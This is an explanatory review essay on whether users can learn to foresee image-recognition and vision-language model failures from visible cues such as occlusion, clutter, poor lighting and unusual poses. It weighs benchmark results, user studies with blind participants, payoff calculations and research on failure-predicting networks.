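# Can people learn when an image-recognition system will fail? Occlusion, clutter, lighting and unusual poses as warning signs

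## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Image-recognition systems are programs that name or describe what is in a picture. The simplest give a photograph a single label, such as "sparrow" or "soup can". Others answer questions about a picture. The most recent of these are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. People use recognition systems to identify plants and birds and to search video, and blind people use them to find out what is in a tin or a medicine box. All of these systems make mistakes, and regular users see some of them. Researchers who study how people work with AI want to know whether that experience teaches users when to expect the next mistake.

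In an appendix to *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) suggested that people can learn when an image-recognition system will fail. They imagined a person who asks a system to identify the species of a bird in a photograph. She can't name the bird herself, so she can't check the answer, but she can see when something hides part of the bird, the scene is cluttered, the light is bad or the pose is odd. Under such conditions, they wrote, the system "will likely fail". Someone who had learned this from past experience would know when to trust the system.

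Many experiments in this field use questions that anybody can answer by looking at the picture, such as how many people are in it or whether it is raining. People don't need software for those questions. The system is useful when they don't know the answer, but then they can't spot its mistakes by looking. The birdwatcher avoids this problem by judging the photograph instead of the answer, which seems to take no knowledge of birds. If that works, people can oversee a system on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

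The same appendix mentions three more cases. One is surveillance video too long for anyone to watch. The user could answer the question from any single frame, and a glance at the footage would tell her whether it is dark or crowded. The other two are a blind user and a person working with a remote-controlled robot, who may not be looking at the image. For these two, Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote more loosely of a sense of which environments and kinds of question the system can be trusted with. Their experiments covered only people who could see the picture, and did not vary the four conditions.

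*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, has the same passage without the word "likely", saying only that the system "will fail". A single correct answer about a half-hidden bird refutes the 2017 wording, but testing the 2018 wording requires error rates. "Likely" can mean that the system gets most such pictures wrong, or only that it errs on them more often than on clean ones. The second, weaker reading is enough for a failure condition, which is a visible property of an image under which the system errs more often.

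### Knowing how often and knowing when

In psychology, a mental model is a simplified representation of the world that a person uses to take in new information and make predictions (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). The part that matters here is the user's working idea of when a recognition system is right and when it is wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formalized this in *Beyond Accuracy*. Let *x* be an input and *h(x)* the system's output. The error boundary is a function *f*: (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}, which separates the inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong. The user's mental model is a function *m*: *x′* → {T, F}, which marks the inputs on which she trusts the system, where *x′* contains only the features available to her. The birdwatcher argument is that an *m* built from a few visible properties of photographs can come close enough to *f* to be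 worth using.

To measure *m*, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a task called failure prediction, in which the participant sees an image and a question and predicts whether the system will answer correctly, before seeing its answer. In the 2017 version, they explain that they withheld the answer because anyone who saw it could check it against the picture. The birdwatcher does see the answer but cannot check it. She may still get a hint from it, for instance if the system names a penguin in a Norwegian forest. Failure prediction leaves out such hints and tests only what she can foresee from the photograph and the question.

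Scores on the task are easy to misread because of the base rate, the system's overall share of correct answers. In an invented example, a system names the bird correctly in 80 of 100 photographs. Foliage hides part of the bird in 30 of the photographs, and 15 of the 20 errors are among those. The other 5 errors are among the 70 clear photographs.

| How the user predicts | Correct predictions (of 100) | Errors foreseen (of 20) | Correct answers doubted (of 80) |
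|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects success | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects failure on 20 photographs picked at random | 68, on average | 4, on average | 16, on average |
| Expects failure whenever foliage hides part of the bird | 80 | 15 | 15 |

The user who watches for foliage scores no better than the one who always expects success, but she predicts three quarters of the errors, while the other user predicts none. She has better discrimination, which is how well a user's predictions separate the system's errors from its successes, whatever the base rate. The user who guesses at random has learned the base rate exactly but has no discrimination, because she doubts a fifth of both the wrong answers and the right ones.

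A high score for discrimination does not prove that someone has learned from experience either. Most people find a half-hidden bird hard to name and may assume that software does too, so a newcomer could follow the foliage rule before seeing the system make any mistakes. To show that experience taught her the rule, a researcher has to compare her discrimination before and after she sees the system's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to distinguish three things: what people expect before any experience, what they learn about how often the system errs, and what they learn about when it errs.

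Some evidence suggests that people learn how often to trust an AI separately from when to trust it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fits a model in which each participant has a baseline trust in an AI and a sensitivity to the confidence it displays, with learning rates that determine how much each outcome changes them. With an overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. For sensitivity to confidence, it was 0.05 after errors and 0.55 after correct answers. In this model, a participant could therefore learn a lot from a mistake about how often to trust the AI but almost nothing about when. However, the cue was a displayed confidence level, and a visual cue such as a shaded branch across a bird may be harder to notice.

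### The steps of the argument

The birdwatcher's conclusion depends on six claims. Any one of them could be false while the others hold.

**The conditions must predict errors.** If a system did as well on hidden, cluttered, badly lit and oddly posed birds as on clear ones, users would have nothing to learn from these conditions. Comparing error rates would test this. Even if the conditions raise the error rate, most errors could still occur without them. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models partly on photographs of plant and animal species from a collection with no deliberately poor images. They counted a species as recognised only if the model said yes to its true name and no to three decoys. Some failures came from species the models did not recognise in ordinary photographs. Others occurred after the model had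 recognised the species. For example, one model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed its native range on the east coast of North America, although the moth comes from Asia and Europe. Users can't detect either kind of failure from the quality of the picture. If a system misnames a rare warbler in a sharp portrait, a user who trusts every clear photograph will accept the wrong name.

**The user can perceive these conditions.** Anyone can see shade and foliage. Unusual poses are harder to recognize, because what counts as unusual depends on the kind of bird. A bittern pointing its bill at the sky looks strange to a novice, but the pose is normal for bitterns. Bansal and colleagues describe the general problem as a mismatch of representations, in which inputs that differ for the model can look the same to a person, who then cannot understand why the model fails on some and succeeds on others.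 This step would fail if people looking at the photographs could not sort them by condition in a way that tracks the model's errors.

**The user finds out when the system was wrong.** The birdwatcher needs the system because she can't identify the birds herself, so she can't easily notice its errors either. She has to get the truth from a field guide, a better-informed friend or a second look when the bird hops into the open. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much such feedback matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their participants discussed reasoning questions, without pictures, with an AI assistant whose earlier advice had been always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21%.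 Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. How often an assistant is right is about the simplest thing to learn about it, and people missed it without feedback. Learning when a system errs should be harder. The step fails if users seldom learn the truth in ordinary use, or learn it mainly for common birds in good view, because they would then have little evidence about the hidden ones.

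**The user generalises to new images.** Suppose she remembers the system failing on a photograph of a wren behind a branch. She has to learn that the branch was the warning sign, not the wren, the season or the time of day. If people who have received feedback do no better than people who have received none at predicting which new photographs the system will get wrong, they have not generalised, however well they remember the old photographs.

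**The claim assumes that the system stays the same.** Companies update recognition systems, and an update can change the pattern of errors a user has just learned. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses how to design updates that improve a system while keeping it compatible with what its users expect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raised the worry in the 2017 version of their paper and reported that, in informal studies, people's skill at predicting one model carried over to another. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence. They also proposed familiarising users with the system again at every major update. The argument would fail if a rule separated the old version's errors from its successes but did not do so for the new version.

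**The user acts on the knowledge.** Someone may foresee an error and still accept the answer because she is in a hurry or has nothing better to go on. If people who predict failures well rely on the system just as much when it fails as people who predict them badly, the knowledge has no practical value. Checking an answer is worthwhile only when the chance of error multiplied by the harm of a wrong answer outweighs the time and effort of checking, and a wrong answer does a casual birdwatcher almost no harm.

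She can also do more than accept or reject the system's answer. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a user study in which researchers planted failure rules in an AI that played a battle game. Under one rule, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this rule could switch the AI off at the right moment, but they could also use their own units to draw the enemy out of that quadrant. Similarly, the birdwatcher can wait until the bird leaves the bush and take another photograph, which is probably the easiest way for her to use a failure condition.

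### Users who do not see the image

A blind user may know that a condition causes errors without being able to tell when it is present. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to caption images. The respondents already believed that photo quality affects captions. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the effect of poor framing at 3.54, blur at 3.5 and lighting at 3.15. When asked how well their tools helped them assess the lighting in their own photographs, they gave an average rating of 2.35. Only six were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph was not good enough.

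Garg and colleagues also found that the best of four vision-language models identified household products correctly in 98% of clean photographs and 75% of flawed ones. At least four of five crowdworkers had flagged the flaws, so a sighted user would probably have seen these warning signs.

Errors are also harder to discover. More than half of the survey's respondents checked product captions with a sighted person rarely or less often. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) had 12 blind and low-vision people try an object-recognition app at home on 15 grocery items. Participants caught about half of the app's errors, and a second attempt brought no significant improvement. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind users who believed a recogniser was right were almost as certain of its wrong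 outputs as of its right ones. It also cites a finding that blind users often blame their own photograph for a wrong answer. They may well be right, and their explanation is close to the birdwatcher's rule, but a user who cannot tell which flaw in the photograph caused the error learns little about when to expect the next one.

Blind users have other ways to check a tool's output. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes people who first try a tool where little is at risk, use their other senses, ask a sighted person or compare the result with a second app's. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing users several machine descriptions of the same image, so that they can treat disagreement as a warning.

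People can also recognise some of the original conditions without seeing the image. One participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) would use a visual question-answering system alone by day to get from one place to another, with limited trust, but avoided doing so at night. That may have been ordinary caution about walking in the dark, but a person can know that it is night without seeing a photograph. A robot's operator might likewise know from a floor plan that the machine has entered an unlit cellar. But neither would know that a passer-by had just stepped in front of the camera.

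## Do occlusion, clutter, lighting and unusual poses make recognition fail?

To find out whether a condition causes errors, researchers compare a system's accuracy on images with and without it. They can alter a set of photographs, for instance by darkening them, so that only the condition changes. They can also collect photographs in which the condition already occurs, which are more like the ones users take. But photographs taken in the dark also show different things from those taken in bright light, so something other than darkness may explain lower accuracy.

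The early evidence comes from classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Alcorn and colleagues reported in 2019 that they did much worse on objects rotated into unusual poses. ObjectNet, a test set from the same year, shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. In 2022, ImageNet-X labelled the factors present in images that classifiers got wrong. Most research has since moved to vision-language models. For these, the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task, and the tasks are often quite different from naming a bird.

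### Occlusion

Occlusion means that something in front of an object hides part of it. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a test for robots that follow instructions in words, measures its severity by area:

*S* = (*A*_full − *A*_visible) / *A*_full

Here *A*_full is the area the object covers in an unobstructed picture and *A*_visible is the area that still shows. If a wren covers 2,000 pixels and a branch leaves 500 of them showing, *S* is 0.75. The formula treats all parts of the object alike. A leaf over a warbler's head and a leaf over its belly can give the same *S*, although the head is usually more useful for telling warblers apart.

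An obstacle hides part of an object and adds evidence about something else, so the system has to rely on the visible parts and what usually goes with them. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference in *CAPTURE* by having vision-language models count the objects in a pattern partly covered by a black box. The models had to give the total as if the pattern continued behind the box. The test used 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as rows of bottle caps, and 1,250 drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares. Each picture was shown with and without the box.

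Pothiraj and colleagues calculated the error of each answer *ŷ* against the true count *y* as |*y* − *ŷ*| / (|*y*| + |*ŷ*|), then reported the average as a percentage. In one of their examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mistook 20 bread rolls for a four-by-four grid and answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11%.

The box raised the four models' average error from 21.1% to 27.4% on the photographs and from 9.3% to 14.2% on the drawings. On the photographs, the error of Qwen2-VL, a small open model, rose from 19.0% to 29.3%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 13.3% to 14.8%. GPT-4o also miscounted objects in plain view, so most of its error on the photographs had little to do with occlusion. Its error on the drawings was lower but rose more, from 5.9% to 9.7%. Three students who counted a sample of the covered photographs had an error of 3.8%.

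Counting objects behind a box requires inferring how many are there without seeing them, whereas a system naming a bird behind a twig can use the part of the bird that is visible. Pothiraj and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that vision-language models already classify single occluded objects with high accuracy. If that holds for birds, occlusion, the best-known warning sign in the birdwatcher's argument, is a weak one. It may not hold, because telling apart two similar species, unlike telling a cup from a chair, can depend on one small patch of plumage.

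*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built a question-answering benchmark from 1,365 images with realistic occlusion, and described performance on such images as under-explored. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) allows an indirect comparison between occlusion and other changes to an image. It tested 11 open vision-language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with the images altered in 49 ways. Three of the alterations masked part of the picture, over the centre, at random or in a grid. On the more visual of the two sets, even the strongest version of each mask lowered accuracy less than turning the picture upside down did.

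### Clutter

A cluttered scene contains many objects close together. Researchers measure clutter by the number of objects, by how busy the surface behind them is, or by having people tag each photograph as cluttered or not. In most of their experiments, they ask for a count because it is easy to check.

There are two accounts of why crowding causes errors. A vision-language model cuts a picture into small square patches before processing it. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) points out that objects close together may fall into a single patch, so the model mistakes several for one. In that case, the information is lost in the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image.

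*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the vision encoder keeps the objects apart and the count is lost later, in the part of the model that produces text. The researchers tested a model whose training images never contained more than 49 objects. A simple linear function could read the number of objects from the encoder's output well beyond that range, for instance with 120 objects, but the model's written answers were still wrong. The images were synthetic, so patches may matter more in photographs, where objects overlap and vary in size.

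The cleanest evidence that crowding reduces accuracy also comes from synthetic images, where researchers can change the background and leave everything else alone. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), most models had a relative error below 0.1 when counting fewer than ten objects. The error grew with every increase in the number of objects, and faster beyond about 30. Textured backgrounds and patterned objects also increased the error.

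The result is less clear with real photographs. *CountQA* (2025) sorted its images into "focused" and "cluttered". Some models did worse on the cluttered ones, but several of the best, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did slightly better. The likely reason is that the cluttered photographs contained fewer objects to count, an average of 11.5 against 15.7 in the focused ones. Someone who expected more errors on the cluttered photographs would have been wrong about o4-mini. The number of objects was a better guide, but even with one to five objects, the top model gave the exact number only 60.3% of the time.

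Models also make many errors on crowded scenes in tasks other than counting. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on 2,720 questions about densely populated scenes. The questions covered six categories of simple visual task that need no special knowledge. The best model, o3, a leading OpenAI model of 2025, answered 69.5% of all the questions correctly and 19.6% of those in the hardest group. These scores don't show how many of the errors came from the crowding, because that would require asking the same questions about emptier scenes.

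A birdwatcher can't learn much from this about how well the system will recognize a single bird in a busy hedge. She has good reason to doubt the system's count of dunlins in a flock, but a large flock might even help it identify them as dunlins, because it shows the system many views of the same species.

### Backgrounds that do not fit

Several studies that seem to be about clutter actually test whether an object fits its surroundings. A penguin in an empty car park, for example, is out of place, but the photograph is not cluttered. Users would have to look for a different warning sign in each case.

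Recognition systems use backgrounds as evidence because certain objects usually appear in certain places. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured this effect and found that models relied mostly on the object but also used its surroundings. The researchers erased the main object from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and filled in the gap. Six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of the pictures on average, although they had about a thousand labels to choose from. When the researchers instead put objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

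Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into 1,137 backgrounds that matched them more or less well. To grade the match they used the classifiers themselves. A classifier stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each label, and labels for things that look alike tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. If *u_i* is the vector for the pasted object and *u_j* the vector for the object that originally stood there, their distance is

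*D_ij* = 1 − (*u_i* · *u_j*) / (‖*u_i*‖ ‖*u_j*‖)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The researchers standardised the distances from ten classifiers and averaged them. A hen in the place of another bird gets a small distance, and a hen in the place of a television a large one. They tested 35 models, and every one of them did worse as the distance grew. Between the best and the worst matches, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points. The decline remained after they allowed for the size and position of the pasted object.

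Researchers examined how these errors arise in one classifier. In most of the errors, few patches of the image supported the right label. In some, many patches supported the right label but the final answer was still wrong, so the error may have arisen when the classifier combined the patches. A correction based on the individual patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images the researchers had analysed.

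Most of the decline in this study came from natural scenes, and in many man-made settings the models did better when the match was worse. The steady decline also appeared only when the researchers graded the match by visual categories that models had learned, not when they used WordNet, a database of how the meanings of words are related. Birdwatchers probably judge whether a bird belongs somewhere by what they know about birds and places, so the settings that seem oddest to them may not be the ones where the model makes the most errors.

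The 35 models were mostly classifiers and did not include the newest commercial systems. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) did test GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in the second half of 2025. It took 50 easy yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, kept the pictures and changed the object. For a photograph of a baseball field with a vehicle in it, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became "Is there a vehicle in the image?" For a field with a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep, and the right answer was still no. The answers were scored with macro F1, which gives 100 to a perfect model and 33 to a model that always answers no. GPT-5 fell from 100 to 61, and three open models fell from 96–98 to about 58.

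Although the pictures were the same, the objects were not, so visual difficulty could still explain some of the fall, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. A vehicle parked behind a baseball field may be small, blurred or half-hidden, while the bat is probably in the foreground. Their full benchmark, with 2,000 questions about 1,000 images, has this problem by design. For the questions where the answer was yes, the researchers chose only among objects that covered less of the picture than the median object. They then gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects and kept the small ones that it did not predict would be there. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on this benchmark, slightly behind an open model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 79.6. This comparison may be unfair to GPT-5, because it had helped to pick questions that went against its own predictions.

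Half of the questions are about objects that are absent. GPT-5 reported a sports ball in a photograph of an empty baseball field, and the error came from how ordinary the scene looked. A user who watches for strange scenes would not have expected this mistake.

### Lighting

Poor light harms a photograph in two ways. The camera collects less light, so the differences between bright and dark areas shrink. The random errors of the sensor also become larger relative to what is left, which shows up as grain. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, simulated both. Photographers measure exposure in steps, each of which halves the light, so a reduction of Δ*EV* steps turns a brightness *x* into

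*x′* = 2^(−Δ*EV*) *x*

Their five levels of darkness range from 2 steps, a quarter of the original light, to 9 steps, about one five-hundredth. They made two versions of each picture, one that was only darker and one that also had sensor noise. In their comparison, the noisy version matched real low-light photographs better, and it was also harder for the models.

The benchmark has about 9,400 multiple-choice questions, such as what kind of room a picture shows or which object is closest, covering 52 indoor scenes. All the vision-language models lost accuracy as the pictures got darker. On the darkest ones, some did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the text of the question. One open model answered "black" to 88% of questions about colour, although black was correct for only 15%. It also missed 89% of the objects that were present, but seldom reported objects that were absent.

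These are extreme conditions, and less severe darkness lowered the accuracy of the strongest model in the study much less. In a separate test with open-ended questions about indoor scenes, GPT-4o scored 75.0% with normal light, 72.4% with a sixteenth of the light and 66.8% with less than a hundredth. People scored 85.1%, 74.2% and 50.7%. At the darkest level, someone who judged by how well she could see the scene herself would have expected GPT-4o to fail more often than it did.

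Saxena and colleagues found an even smaller effect. The strongest darkening in their test cost nine models an average of 1.6 percentage points on MMBench, a set of questions about everyday pictures. Mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through slightly uneven glass and which a person might hardly notice, cost them 8.1 points. To put such losses in proportion, Saxena and colleagues divided them by what the picture contributes in the first place:

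relative error = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy with no image)

The models answered about 40% of MMBench questions correctly without a picture, and seeing the picture raised their accuracy by about 47 percentage points on average. The darkening removed about 3% of that gain, and the mild blur about 17%. How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how many errors it caused. This is a problem for the birdwatcher, who has only the picture's appearance to judge by.

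The two studies are compatible if darkness does little harm until very little light remains. Ordinary phones also brighten dark scenes before a recognition system receives the picture, which could help or harm recognition. In Park and colleagues' test, software that brightens dark images improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but lowered it at the three milder ones.

Developers can also add a second sensor. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) pairs an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each point. Event cameras work better in extreme light, though very few people use them to photograph birds. Across 17 brightness levels, the combined system counted objects correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the next best model. It gained more on multiple-choice questions, at 8.4 points.

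### Unusual poses

A pose is unusual if photographs seldom show the object from that side or that way up. Recognition systems learn mainly from photographs from ordinary viewpoints, and an unusual pose can hide familiar features or reveal misleading ones. Researchers can control the pose precisely by rotating a 3D computer model of the object.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made 147 images of 51 kinds of object without backgrounds, some upright and some rotated. People and models had to pick the right name from two, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

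| Who or what answered | Upright (% correct) | Rotated (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| People, with no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |

The classifiers seemed to rely on details, while people used the overall structure. All the classifiers labeled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches. People could rule that out from the overall shape. When people saw the rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds, they were 69.8% correct, about as bad as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes.

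The figures for the rotated images overstate how often an unusual pose causes an error. Nearly half of those images were in the test because another classifier, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and the wrong answer choice was the label EfficientNet had given. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, still far below their score on upright images, so the selection explains only part of the drop.

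The two Gemini models did almost as well as people, and rotation lowered their accuracy only slightly, even on the images EfficientNet had failed on. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data may have differed, or that vision-language models can reinterpret a picture after receiving the two possible names. Claude and GPT-4o could also do this but did worse, so the second explanation is incomplete.

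Later tests suggest that orientation still matters for smaller open models. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, turning MMBench pictures upside down lowered accuracy more, on average, than 39 of the 42 alterations that came in several strengths, each at its strongest. Part of this loss may come from questions about what is above or below something, because turning the picture over changes the right answer. Upside-down pictures are also rare in practice, and software can turn them back, though it can't show the side of a bird that faced away from the camera.

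Ollikka and colleagues rotated rigid objects, but living birds also change shape, as when a heron folds its neck or a duck tips head-down to feed. A system may have learned from thousands of photographs of ducks feeding this way. Whether a pose is unusual for the system depends on its training pictures, which users can't inspect.

### Newer and smaller models

Recognition has improved so much that some of these conditions may now be less useful as warning signs. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. Each model described each picture in one sentence. When one of the newer models left out something important, the researchers asked it follow-up questions to find out whether it had missed the object, misnamed it or just not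 mentioned it. The newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, almost never missed or misnamed objects.

Murlidaran and Eckstein did not choose their pictures for poor light or hidden objects, so the result doesn't show that models can now describe such pictures reliably. They also covered a third of each image with a black mask, in three different positions, to see which regions a description depended on. The newer models sometimes depended on different regions from people. A user may therefore worry about a branch that hides the part of a bird she would need to identify it, when the system is using another part.

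Among the leading commercial models in these studies, crowded scenes caused o3 the most obvious trouble, and GPT-5 often failed on objects that did not fit their surroundings or that the surroundings wrongly suggested. Unusual poses seriously impaired older classifiers and some 2024 models but barely affected Gemini 1.5. Darkness affected GPT-4o mainly when it was extreme. The evidence on occlusion is the weakest, because it comes from a counting task in which the best model was GPT-4o. None of these studies reports how often a model as strong as GPT-5 misnames a half-hidden object or one in an odd pose, and all the commercial models named here have successors.

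The evidence is mixed on whether small models, such as those that run on a phone, are more fragile than large ones. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two models had both answered correctly. One model had 7 billion parameters, in a compressed form, and the other had half a billion. Each lost 3 percentage points. With so few images, the test could have missed a real difference, and Erol did not test lighting, occlusion or pose. Saxena and colleagues found that a model's family mattered more than its size. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost more than a tenth of its accuracy under 3.8% of the alterations, while a Gemma model with 12 billion did so under 8.3%. A user who switches to an app with a different model of the same size may therefore have to learn new warning signs.

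Most of these experiments also change one thing at a time. A bird in a hedge at dusk is half-hidden, badly lit and surrounded by leaves, and all three together could reduce accuracy more than the separate results suggest. This may be one reason why even the best model in Garg and colleagues' study lost far more accuracy on flawed photographs of household products than the models in *VLM-RobustBench* lost under the strongest darkening.

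## How regular must errors be before a person can learn them?

A condition can raise a system's error rate a lot and still be a poor guide to whether the system will fail on a particular photograph. Suppose a bird-naming app processes 1,000 photographs, and the bird is partly hidden, or occluded, in 200 of them. The app gets 30% of the occluded birds wrong and 5% of the others, which makes 60 errors and 40 errors respectively. A user who predicts failure whenever the bird is occluded will correctly predict 60 failures and 760 successes, or 82% of the results. A user who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time.

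She can still profit from the rule, because some mistakes cost more than others. In a game that Bansal and colleagues used to study mental models, players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for overriding the system. With those payoffs, the birdwatcher would do as follows:

| Which answers she overrides | Correct predictions | Wrong answers avoided (of 100) | Right answers overridden (of 900) | Earnings in cents |
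|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All those on occluded birds | 82% | 60 | 140 | 2,400 |
| Exactly the wrong ones | 100% | 100 | 0 | 3,600 |

On the occluded birds, the 140 right answers earn her 560 cents and the 60 wrong ones cost her 960. Overriding all 200 answers saves her the net loss of 400 cents, a quarter of what she would save if she could foresee every error.

The gain depends on the payoffs. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, accepting it earns on average

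4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents

which is positive only when *p* is below 20%. More generally, if a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, she should override when *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *l*). Knowing about a condition changes her decisions only if this threshold lies between the error rates with and without the condition. Here 20% lies between 5% and 30%. If a wrong answer cost 96 cents, the threshold would be 4% and she should override everything, including the clear photographs.

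An improvement in the app can make the rule useless too. If the app erred on 15% of occluded birds and 2.5% of the others, occlusion would still multiply the error rate by six. But both rates would be under the threshold, and she would earn 3,000 cents by accepting everything and 2,800 by overriding the occluded birds. Overriding is also free in the game, but a real birdwatcher has to open her field guide. In the original example, she loses 2 cents on average by accepting an answer about an occluded bird, so checking is worthwhile only if she would do it for less than 2 cents.

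### How much of an error shows in the image?

To find out how much a photograph gives away about a coming error, researchers have trained programs to predict the errors of recognition systems.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, complained that vision systems fail "abruptly without warning or explanation". Their program, ALERT, predicted how well a system would do on individual images. They tested it on several tasks, including dividing a picture into labelled regions and estimating how memorable a picture is.

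In *Towards Transparent Systems* (2014), Aayush Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh looked for descriptions of failure that a person could use. They grouped misclassified images by attributes with everyday names, using a statistical method that penalised each attribute it used to keep the descriptions short. The resulting "specification sheets" predicted failures in recognising faces and animal species better than several baselines did. This is encouraging, because attributes people can name carried some information about when a system would misidentify an animal. But recognition systems made far more mistakes in 2014 than they do now, and predictions that beat a baseline may still be too inaccurate to act on.

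Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, put the question to more modern networks. They trained one network, which they called the mentor, to predict the errors of another, the mentee. When tested, the mentor receives only the image, as the birdwatcher does, and predicts whether the mentee will label it correctly. To keep the base rate from inflating the scores, Han and Zhang used what statisticians call balanced accuracy:

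balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers predicted to be right + share of wrong answers predicted to be wrong)

Always predicting success scores 100% on images the recognition model (the "mentee") classifies correctly and 0% on those it misclassifies, which averages to 50%. SuperMentor, the best of the "mentor" models that predict the mentee's errors, scored 70.4% on photographs from ImageNet. The best of seven other methods scored 66.7%, and a simple threshold on the mentee's own confidence scored 65.1%.

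By the same measure, the occlusion rule in the invented example scores 72%, since it flags 60% of the errors and passes 84% of the right answers. This one visible condition would predict errors slightly better than SuperMentor did on its own images, which suggests that the example makes errors easier for the birdwatcher to predict than they would be in practice.

A balanced accuracy of 70% is also less useful than it sounds when errors are rare. On the same 1,000 photographs, a predictor that correctly classified 70% of both the errors and the right answers would flag 70 of the 100 errors, but also 270 of the 900 right answers. A user who overrode every flagged answer would earn 2,040 cents, just 40 more than if she ignored the predictor. With the occlusion rule she would earn 400 more, even though its balanced accuracy is nearly the same, because it raises fewer false alarms.

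A person might beat SuperMentor's score by noticing things in a photograph that the network missed. But SuperMentor had much more training than any user will get. Han and Zhang trained their mentors on 70% of each set of test images, or about 35,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

The average also covers pictures that have little to do with birdwatching. Han and Zhang used ordinary photographs, adversarial images with small changes designed to mislead the mentee, and images altered by grain, blur, spatter or oversaturated colours. SuperMentor scored 73.1% on one kind of adversarial image, so it must have scored below its average on some of the others. None of these tests isolated occlusion, clutter, darkness or pose, although spatter covers small parts of a picture. *FailSAE* (2026), a more recent predictor for vision-language models, uses the same four alterations.

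On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, mentors that learned only whether the mentee was right averaged 59.3%, while those that also learned to reproduce the probabilities it gave to each label averaged 64.9%. Mentors that learned its chosen label instead of the probabilities did almost as well. If people are similar, they would learn more from seeing what the app called the bird than from being told only that it was wrong.

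It also mattered which errors the mentors learned from. With one type of attack on CIFAR-10 images, mentors trained on slightly altered images scored 74.3%, while those trained on heavily altered ones scored 49.7%, no better than chance. Han and Zhang attribute this to slightly altered images lying close to the point at which the mentee changes its answer. A user who has seen an app fail only on very poor photographs may likewise have learned little about borderline ones.

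### Warnings inside the system

Developers often predict errors from the confidence score in the system's output. They commonly accept confident answers automatically and have the system abstain from the rest. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) is about the wrong answers that are accepted because the system is confident. The network's internal representation of the image contains information that the confidence score leaves out, and a predictor can use both. This helps most with weak models and natural changes in the kind of picture, and only a little where confidence already ranks right answers above wrong ones well. Birdwatchers can't see the internal representation, so at least some of the information that could warn them of errors is unavailable to them.

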